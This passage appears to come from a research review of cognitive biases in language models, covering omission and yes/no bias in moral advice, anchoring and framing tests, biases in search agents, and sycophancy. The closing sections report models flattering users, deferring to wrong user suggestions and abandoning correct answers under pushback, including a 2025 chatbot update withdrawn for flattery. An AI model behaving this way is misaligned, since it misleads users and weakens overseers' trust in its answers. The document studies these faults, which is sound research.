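Both earlier views assume that models make human errors often enough to matter. On a third view, the resemblance between model and human errors is partial or superficial. A model may exaggerate one human bias, lack another, and have quirks that no person has. A reviewer's knowledge of people would then be little help in working out where the model goes wrong, but she would also have less reason to fear sharing its blind spots.

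### Moral advice that depends on the question

The best-known evidence concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Psychologists have documented it in people for decades. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models have it too.

Their first study compared four models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household should save water in a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than the participants. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals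 hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, names the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Newer models have since superseded all four.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

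The second study, with 474 new participants, replicated the omission bias and found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. This can lead to contradictions. If your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, you cannot consistently answer "no" both when asked whether you would leave the call to help and when asked whether you would stay on it rather than help. In a third study, Cheung and colleagues gave 491 people and the same models everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media.

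An overseer who knew only about human biases would have expected the omission bias, though not its strength, and would have had no reason to look for the bias towards "no".

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with pretraining only, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. If the omission bias came from human text alone, the pretrained version should have had it too. The omission bias may therefore have a different origin, even though it looks human. This result covers one family of models and two biases, and may not extend to others. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary signs that models without fine-tuning are biased towards options whose rewards were high relative to their alternatives.

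### What a model's "no" consists of

A model's yes/no answer combines its judgement with its bias toward a particular word or position on the page. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, swapped the printed order of "yes" and "no", and in other trials replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. The paper scores each influence on the answer between −1 and +1.

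Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest apparent bias, −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards whichever option came last. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had an apparent bias of just −0.08, so an auditor who only flipped the question would have passed it. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever course of action that verdict favoured.

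People's survey answers also shift with wording and order, and Huang collected no new human data, so these results can't show how far the models differ from people. They do show that the label "yes–no bias" can cover quite different faults in different models. Some of the error also comes from the answer format. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them, the decisions agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87).

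### Failing where people succeed

Models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with moral judgement and that few people would make. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. Four people tried one question from each family without a calculator or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right.

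The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each. The five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few failures. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies, so a reviewer would struggle to guess which variant that was.

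Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model gave the stock answer to a familiar puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. People make that kind of mistake too. Three of four human raters named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

The order of difficulty for models was nearly the reverse of the order for people. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

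This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if some model on a test panel had failed it. They also required that a failure by a leading model would look absurd, which excludes many of the mistakes a person might make. We therefore can't infer from the results what share of models' errors in ordinary use are unlike human ones. The results are also limited evidence about biases of judgement, since a model that miscounts mugs could still be anchored as a person is.

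Comparisons of reasoning errors give a more mixed picture. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that, on 56 tasks where both people and models had made mistakes, the models' mistakes fell into human-like categories, but the order of presentation affected models less strongly and less consistently than people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found a closer match on everyday cause-and-effect problems, where changing a single word could lead both people and models to make mistakes. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt format, one model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual participants' answers as closely as participants matched each other's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that human-like errors become more important to anticipate as models grow more capable. The view that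 models' errors are their own therefore has stronger support for perception and answer formats than for verbal reasoning.

### When a biased answer is not a human bias

A model that gives the same wrong answer as people may not share the bias behind it. Famous experiments such as the disease problem appear in textbooks, and probably in the training text. A model could repeat the typical participant's choice without being susceptible to framing on other problems. It could also repeat the textbook's correction, and so appear free of a bias that it shows on less famous problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models for memorisation of MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions. Accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 20 percentage points when the researchers asked them indirectly.

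Researchers can reply by writing new scenarios, as Malberg and colleagues did with their 30,000 generated tests. This rules out word-for-word recall, but a model might still recognise a framing problem with the names changed. Invented facts offer another check, because no model can have read them. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which is about geography rather than bias, GPT-6 Luna had to pick the original wording of a published description from four versions. It favoured the original 47.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, but it did exactly as well on descriptions that the researchers had made up and never published, so it was probably responding to style rather than remembering the text. The MMLU result also rests on a comparison with random guessing, and may overstate memorisation for a similar reason.

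Another objection is that trivial changes to a prompt can alter the result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were changed to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold.

Paired controls deal with much of this, because a quirk of format that affects both prompts equally cancels out. But the pair has to isolate the bias being tested. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote 218 published moral dilemmas as pairs. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend could put it down. In the first version, the question is whether you will have your friend do so. In the second, your friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. A model that answers "no"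 both times has chosen inaction twice, with opposite results for the deer, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. The rate ranged from 6.3% to 55.0% across eight models, and was lower for the larger model in each of three families.

In this design, though, inaction always goes with the word "no". Suppose a model has no preference between acting and not acting and simply says "no" 70% of the time. It will say "no" to both versions in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, "yes" to both in 9%, and give one of each in 42%. The actual figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 49.1%, 5.0% and 45.9%. The pairs can't rule out this simpler explanation, though Llama may still have had an omission bias. To rule it out, researchers would have to add questions in which "yes" means doing nothing.

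The hardest objection to test is that people and models can reach the same answer by different processes. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training data. A person may give an anchored estimate because she adjusts too little from a starting number, while a model may give one because large numbers tend to follow large numbers in text.

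An overseer who plans to use a remedy from psychology should care what causes a model's errors, though one who only wants to predict the next answer to a similar prompt may not. Lee and colleagues had models give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite and then answer again, a technique psychologists developed to correct people's judgements. This raised the models' measured omission bias on average, whereas asking them to think step by step before answering lowered it.

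### Audits and reviewers under this view

If models' errors are largely their own, an auditor who works through a list of human biases will spend much of her time looking for errors the model doesn't make. She would test for framing and sunk costs, but she might never swap the order of "yes" and "no". She could also misread biases that run in the opposite direction to human ones. A better method would be to vary anything that shouldn't matter, including labels, order and names, and see which changes affect the answer. That takes many more runs, since almost anything might matter. The human list is still a reasonable place to start, since it led Jones and Steinhardt to a real fault in code that deleted files.

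Review is more promising if people and models fail on different cases, because each can then catch the other's mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models averaged 89% on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that one person had got wrong, so the questions people missed were no harder for models. If a model is wrong on 3% of cases and its reviewer on 9%, and their errors are independent, both fail on about 0.3% of cases. If their errors were correlated with a φ of 0.4, both would fail on 2.2%, and the reviewer would miss almost three-quarters of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues measured a φ of 0.41 between people and models, which suggests that independence can't be assumed outside tasks like those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

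A reviewer also has to do enough of the task to notice the mistake. Nobody can tell that "four mugs" is wrong without counting the mugs, and if she counts them herself, the model has saved her no time. She may also overlook mistakes that no person would make, the "alien mistakes" that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

Contradictory advice is easier to detect. A user who asks a chatbot whether to leave a meeting will see nothing odd in a "no". But if she asks in a new conversation whether to stay and gets another "no", she will know that neither answer is worth much.

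## Tests of anchoring, framing and other judgement biases

The three views make different assumptions about which human biases models show. Researchers have given language models classic judgement tests since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The results vary with the model, the task and the scoring method.

### From GPT-3 to larger test sets

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 vignettes from psychology experiments and found several human-like errors. According to Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), they also found that its answers were sensitive to experimental conditions. Also in 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that intuitive errors appeared in earlier GPT models but largely vanished in ChatGPT. Kraishan takes this as an early sign that alignment training, such as RLHF, changes which biases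 a model has.

Later researchers wrote large sets of new scenarios. Malberg and colleagues ran their 30,000 generated tests on 20 models and, according to Kraishan's summary, found human-like bias across all 20.

Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists on 220 scenario templates covering eight biases. A program filled in each template 25 times with different details, and the researchers wrote each scenario at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. In a typical framing question, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because the first has an 89% success rate.

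The average share of biased answers across the eight biases ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 57.3% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Models did well on confirmation bias and availability. They did worst on representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to under 1% of the confirmation questions, 21% of the anchoring questions and 47% of the representativeness questions.

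Larger versions of Qwen2.5 gave a smaller share of biased answers, up to a point. The share fell from 57.3% with half a billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) to 30.6% with 32 billion, and was the same with 72 billion.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Knipper and colleagues had no control prompts. A model that picked a surgeon at random would give the biased answer half the time, so some of the apparent bias in the smallest models may reflect an inability to do the task. Some of the scoring standards are also doubtful. One representativeness question describes one person in overalls and boots and another in smart clothes, then asks which is the therapist and which is the electrician. The scoring treats both answers as equally likely, but overalls are evidence that someone is an electrician.

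Adding detail to the prompt had mixed effects. On availability questions, such as whether to fly after hearing a friend's story of an emergency landing, biased answers fell from 28% at the lowest level of detail to 13% at the fourth. On questions testing overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, biased answers rose from 33% to 48% by the third level. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have drawn attention to the misleading part of the prompt. They also advise users to ask how much of something they need instead of whether they need more than a given amount. This removes the anchor, but users must first notice that their question contains one.

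### Preferences and beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) divides the classic questions into ten about beliefs, such as the probability of an event, and six about preferences, such as choices between gambles. Most of the belief questions have a correct answer. The norm for gambles is expected utility theory, which allows for risk aversion but requires choices to depend on the final outcomes and their probabilities, not on how they are described.

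In the first of two paired preference questions, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both questions, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first question and the gamble in the second. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same switch in all 100 runs, while Meta's Llama 3 70B never did.

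Bini and colleagues tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024: a large recent model, a smaller version of it and a predecessor from each of four developers. On belief questions, the large recent models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, compared with two for its predecessor. On preference questions the trend reversed, and the large recent models were 27 points more likely than their predecessors to give the typical human answer. Larger models were also 24 points more likely than their smaller versions to answer belief questions rationally, and 33 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally. They were 22 points more likely to give human-like answers to preference questions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

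Larger models may just have memorized more from textbooks, which give the correct answer to a belief puzzle but the typical human choice for a preference puzzle. The anchoring question comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper and asks for a percentage that a model trained on enough text may have memorized. The anchor had no effect on GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro in any run. Claude 3 Opus's answers followed it in 57% of runs, and Llama 3 70B's in all of them.

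Two less familiar tasks suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. In one, models saw a chart of 40 values from a random process and forecast the next ones. People tend to overestimate how much a high or low value carries over to the next. The smaller models did too, while the large ones estimated the carryover almost correctly. But the large models also overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead. In the other task, models decided how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart. Larger models gave more weight than smaller ones to the visually striking parts of the chart, which also sway human investors.

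Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by changing the prompt. One sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the results further. They then tried adding a summary of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, and told the model to avoid the mistakes it describes. This warning made the biases worse on the three questions tested, cutting rational answers by about 29 points compared with the single sentence.

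### Medical advice

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (*NEJM AI*), gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro clinical cases involving ten biases and compared the models' recommendations with earlier results from clinicians. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that each case had two versions with the same clinical facts, one worded to trigger a bias, and that the models answered in the role of 500 invented clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location.

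GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten cases. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when given survival rates and in 12% when given the equivalent death rates. This gap of 63 percentage points was larger than the 34 points found among doctors in earlier research. The order of the facts also affected its diagnoses. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. GPT-4 judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers if the patient had done badly and in none if the patient had done well.

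The exception was base-rate neglect. GPT-4 worked out the probability of disease after a screening test almost perfectly, whether the disease was common or rare, a calculation clinicians find hard. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 was mostly rational on questions with a calculable answer.

Gemini 1.0 Pro behaved differently. It showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and on some other biases it moved in the opposite direction from people. For example, it was less likely to order a test when someone pressed for one.

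The study is smaller than its 500 clinicians suggest, because they were all GPT-4 and their invented backgrounds made no significant difference to the biases. Each bias was tested with only one case, so the 63-point gap is a precise measurement of how GPT-4 responded to one description of one operation, but much weaker evidence about framing in medicine as a whole.

GPT-4 did better on medical questions with a correct answer. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, UC Santa Cruz researchers tested six models on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, which they had altered to include common clinical biases. GPT-4 stood out as resilient to these biases. Medical knowledge can outweigh a misleading hint on an exam question, but whether to recommend risky surgery is partly a matter of preference.

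### Whether longer reasoning helps

Psychologists often explain anchoring and framing as errors of fast, intuitive thought that slow, deliberate thought can correct. If a reasoning model's written thinking works like slow thought, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this prediction on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios, five for each of six biases.

The seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly or, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with the same model when its thinking was turned off. The reasoning models ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of thinking, and with none where the developer allowed it. Kraishan collected ten answers to every prompt, making 12,350 calls in total.

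The limits were a poor guide to how much the models thought. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and used over 1,000 tokens on average even when told not to think. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. The size of the bias, ignoring its direction, averaged 0.031 higher in the reasoning models than in their counterparts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Typical sizes were between 0.25 and 0.30, so the interval is consistent with at most a very small benefit. But the reasoning was short, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens per scenario, and longer reasoning might have a different effect.

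The direction of the biases was more surprising. Positive scores are in the human direction.

| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | Direction across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human in all seven |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Opposite in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Opposite in all seven |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Opposite in all seven |
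| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Opposite in all seven |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Opposite in six |

On a scale of 11 budget options from 0% to 100%, the anchoring score corresponds to a shift of about 16 percentage points towards the anchor. The framing score corresponds to a shift of about 34 points, opposite to the shift seen in people.

Kraishan treats only anchoring and framing as statistically established. The 12,350 calls repeat the same scenarios many times, and each bias has only five independent scenarios. With so few, even a shift that appears in every model can fall short of significance. For loss aversion, all seven models leaned the same way on average, but the size of the effect varied widely between scenarios.

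The reversals may occur because developers have trained models so hard to give "rational" answers that the models overcorrect. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. An adviser who cared only about the average payoff would score as reversed on these scenarios, and Kraishan suggests that models may have learned to judge choices this way.

The scenarios could also be responsible, although Kraishan argues that chance in the choice of scenarios would not make seven models lean the same way. All seven answered the same five scenarios for each bias, which Malberg and colleagues had generated from a single pair of templates. If the two framing templates differed in some way besides the frame, that difference could push every model in the same direction. Testing the reversal on framing scenarios from a different source would show whether this had happened.

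Kraishan also tested whether a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering would reduce anchoring. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

### Agents that search for evidence

In all these tests, the model receives its information in the prompt. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied agents that have to search for their information. They built 1,000 invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events. The agent could search the documents by keyword and open any result in full, but had a fixed number of actions. Because the facts were invented, the agent could not have memorised the answers, and the researchers knew which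 documents supported the right answer.

The tests covered ten models, including several from 2026. The table gives the three main effects in percentage points. The first column is the rise in wrong answers when the top search result supported the wrong answer rather than the right one. The second is the fall in the share of agents that switched to a productive line of search after a record of failed work. The third is the fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer.

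| Model | Wrong document first | Failed work in the record | Wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | none detected |
| Claude Fable 5 | unclear | not tested | unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
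| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | none detected | 21.5 |

Fable 5 returned too many empty responses in the first and third tests for the results to be reliable, and its safety filter blocked the invented work records in the second.

#### The order of search results

One question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always had one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the right and wrong documents. In nine of the ten models, putting the wrong document first clearly led to more wrong answers. When the models instead received all the relevant documents in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next, where the difference was 7.5 points.

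The two conditions also differed in the evidence available, so this does not prove that searching makes a model more biased. The full set had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A searching agent had three actions, so after one search it could open at most two documents, typically one for each answer, which left it with a tie. Rank is a reasonable way to break a tie in an ordinary search engine, where the top result is often the more relevant one, but it was meaningless in this test.

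Agents could decline to choose, and some usually did. GLM-5 gave no answer in 89% of its searches, so it had little opportunity to be wrong, while Opus 5 declined in only 3%. A small order effect may reflect caution rather than resistance to bias. GLM-5 also declined in about two-thirds of cases when it had all the evidence, which helps explain why the order made no difference in that condition.

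When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but it chose wrongly in 43% of the trials where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5, however, chose the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document.

#### Work that leads nowhere

For the sunk-cost test, the researchers gave agents an invented record of ten earlier searches that had followed a dead end. To check whether any long record would distract a model, they also tested an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Without any record, all nine models found the productive line of search every time. Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record, but in only 23.5% after the dead-end record. The dead-end record had a much smaller effect on seven other models and none on MiniMax M2.5.

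In people, part of the sunk-cost effect comes from feeling responsible for the earlier decision. Xiao and Yu tested for this in models by describing the same failed work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no detectable difference. A simpler explanation for the models' behaviour is that they continue the pattern in the record. This suggests that a supervisor who passes a stuck task to a fresh agent may not help much if the new agent receives the old one's notes.

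#### A wrong suggestion from the user

In the confirmation test, the user added a sentence to her question saying that she believed a certain answer was right but wasn't sure, and asked the agent to check. The suggested answer was wrong. Each world had three first-hand records supporting the right answer and three later accounts supporting the wrong one. Accuracy fell in six of the nine models with usable results, and by more than 40 points in both GPT-5.6 models. The other three, all Claude models, showed no detectable loss.

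Xiao and Yu traced where the six went wrong:

- The GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. The wrong name appeared in 79% of Luna's searches, up from 14% without the suggestion, and a keyword search for a name tends to return documents that mention it. Opposing evidence came up in 20.5% of Luna's trials, down from 76%.
- Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but often left it unopened. It opened such a document in 25.5% of trials, down from 58%.
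- Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the opposing evidence, but often still got the answer wrong.

The researchers then tried two instructions on six of the models. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer. The first worked better for most models. It raised accuracy by 40 points in GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 in Luna and 23 in Qwen3-Next, mainly by getting them to find or open documents they had missed.

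GLM-5's accuracy also rose 30 points with the first instruction, but it opened opposing evidence only 1.5 points more often. It had already been opening those documents, so the instruction presumably changed how it used them. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. The second instruction lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points. Xiao and Yu do not establish why, but reading more does not reliably help a model that reads the right document and still gives the wrong answer. An overseer who saw only that an agent had consulted both sides could not tell whether it had this problem.

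This test may measure deference to the user as much as confirmation bias. When agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed little in most models, and the only reliable change was an improvement. But the agents' hypotheses also differed from the user's in content, so the comparison doesn't separate deference from confirmation bias.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "framing" for different things. Wang and Redelmeier's surgery case changes survival rates to death rates, which is framing in the classic sense. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) use the word for questions that name a possible answer. In one of their cases, a person wants to sue a shop chain, and the model has to identify the relevant area of law. Across nine open models, accuracy was 70% to 90% when a multiple-choice question named the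 right option, 55% to 62% when it named none, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. This effect is closer to agreeing with a suggestion than to treating gains and losses differently, so it does not contradict Kraishan's reversed framing effect.

The scoring method also affects whether a model appears biased. A model might always prefer the surgeon whose death rate is stated, whatever the numbers. In the example with the 11% death rate and the 83% success rate, Knipper and colleagues would count its choice as unbiased, because the surgeon it picks happens to be the better one. A signed score like Kraishan's would be strongly negative, because the wording moves the model in the opposite direction from people. If researchers ignored the sign, the model would look at least as biased as a person. An overseer would be wrong to call this model either unbiased or human-like.

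The studies also tested models of different ages. Bini and colleagues and Wang and Redelmeier tested models from 2024 or earlier, while Kraishan tested mostly models from 2025. But age can't be the only cause of the different results, since Gemini 1.0 Pro already showed reversed biases when GPT-4 did not. Kraishan used a small sample of the scenarios from Malberg and colleagues and got a different result from theirs, but also tested newer models and collected ten answers per prompt instead of one. Running the old and new models on the full set of scenarios with the same scoring would separate these explanations.

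A model may give good advice about a bias and still show the bias in its own work. In Kraishan's management scenarios, models tended to oppose continuing a failing project, but in the searches that Xiao and Yu set up, most models were less likely to change direction after a dead end. Confirmation bias shows the same contrast. The mistake is easy to see in a vignette, because the whole decision is about it, but harder to see in a long search, where it lies in the choice of the next keyword or in a document the agent doesn't open.

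### Biases that current models still show

Anchoring has the strongest support. All seven of Kraishan's models showed it in the same direction as people do, and Valencia-Clavijo found mostly positive shifts in six much smaller and older models, going back to GPT-2. Nine of the ten models that Xiao and Yu tested showed a related effect, a clear pull towards the first search result. Anchoring is weakest when the model already knows the answer, as GPT-4 seems to have done on the 1974 question. An overseer can reasonably expect an arbitrary number to pull a model's estimate towards it, and should not count on longer reasoning to prevent this.

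A user's wrong suggestion is also a serious problem, though not in every model. The GPT-5.6 models lost over 40 points, while three Claude models showed no detectable loss, so an overseer has to test the model she uses. Persistence after a dead end is common but usually small.

Wording still changes models' answers, but the direction is hard to predict. GPT-4 exaggerated the human framing effect in the surgery case, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show it, and the models Kraishan tested reversed it.

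By 2024, large models had mostly stopped showing base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone), at least on textbook questions. The evidence that recent models show loss aversion and availability bias in the same direction as humans is weak.

Much of this depends on very few studies. Only Xiao and Yu tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 models, and they used short invented documents and a simple keyword search. None of the studies covers the GPT-6 models.

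## Agreement under social pressure: sycophancy and conformity

Xiao and Yu's GPT-5.6 agents lost more than 40 points of accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer. Models respond to social pressure in at least three ways, which may have different causes. A model can defer to a belief the user states in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or it can answer correctly and then abandon that answer when the user objects. Both are forms of sycophancy. A model can also conform by changing its answer to match a group's, even if the user has expressed no view.

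People do all of these things, so models may have picked them up from human text. Deferring and giving way could also come from RLHF, which can reward agreement. A developer who wants to remove sycophancy needs to know where it came from, because better ratings won't necessarily remove a habit the model learned from human text.

### Early measurements and the GPT-4o update

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies in which users stated their views, then asked the models for their own opinions on politics, philosophy or AI research. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount that large models tended to agree with the user after pretraining alone, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

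Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five finished chatbots they tested in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They also analysed records of people choosing between two answers, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the features that best predicted the choice. Both people and preference models, which stand in for human raters during RLHF, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Many researchers concluded that RLHF was the main cause of sycophancy.

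In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite such accounts as consistent with their theory of how RLHF amplifies agreement. The episode is good evidence that rewards can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show where the sycophancy came from.

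### When the two kinds of sycophancy appear in training

Yao and colleagues looked for the origin by testing 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. They used multiple-choice questions, which let them read off the probability a model gave to each option. A model's firmness is how far its own answer is ahead of the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

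gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, a log-probability gap of log 8 ≈ 2.1. Another gives them 60% and 20%, a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.1. A suggestion that narrows this gap by 1.5 in both models changes the second model's answer but not the first's, though it influenced both equally. Counting only changed answers can therefore make a more confident model look less sycophantic.

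Every model that Yao and colleagues tested deferred to a claim in the prompt, including those that had only been pretrained. Sources also had the same order of influence on the pretrained models as on the finished chatbots, with a professor swaying both more than an unreliable source did. This tendency may develop very early in pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which one model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens.

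A model may learn this kind of deference because it helps predict text, rather than by copying a human weakness. People who write "the answer is B" are often right, and professors are right more often than most. Deference becomes a fault when it leads the model to abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained version, even when the two had been equally confident. If the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up confident answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because someone weighing evidence would be slowest to give up the answers they were surest of.

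Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families after each stage of training. Each range in the table covers the three families.

| Test | Pretraining only | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
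| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

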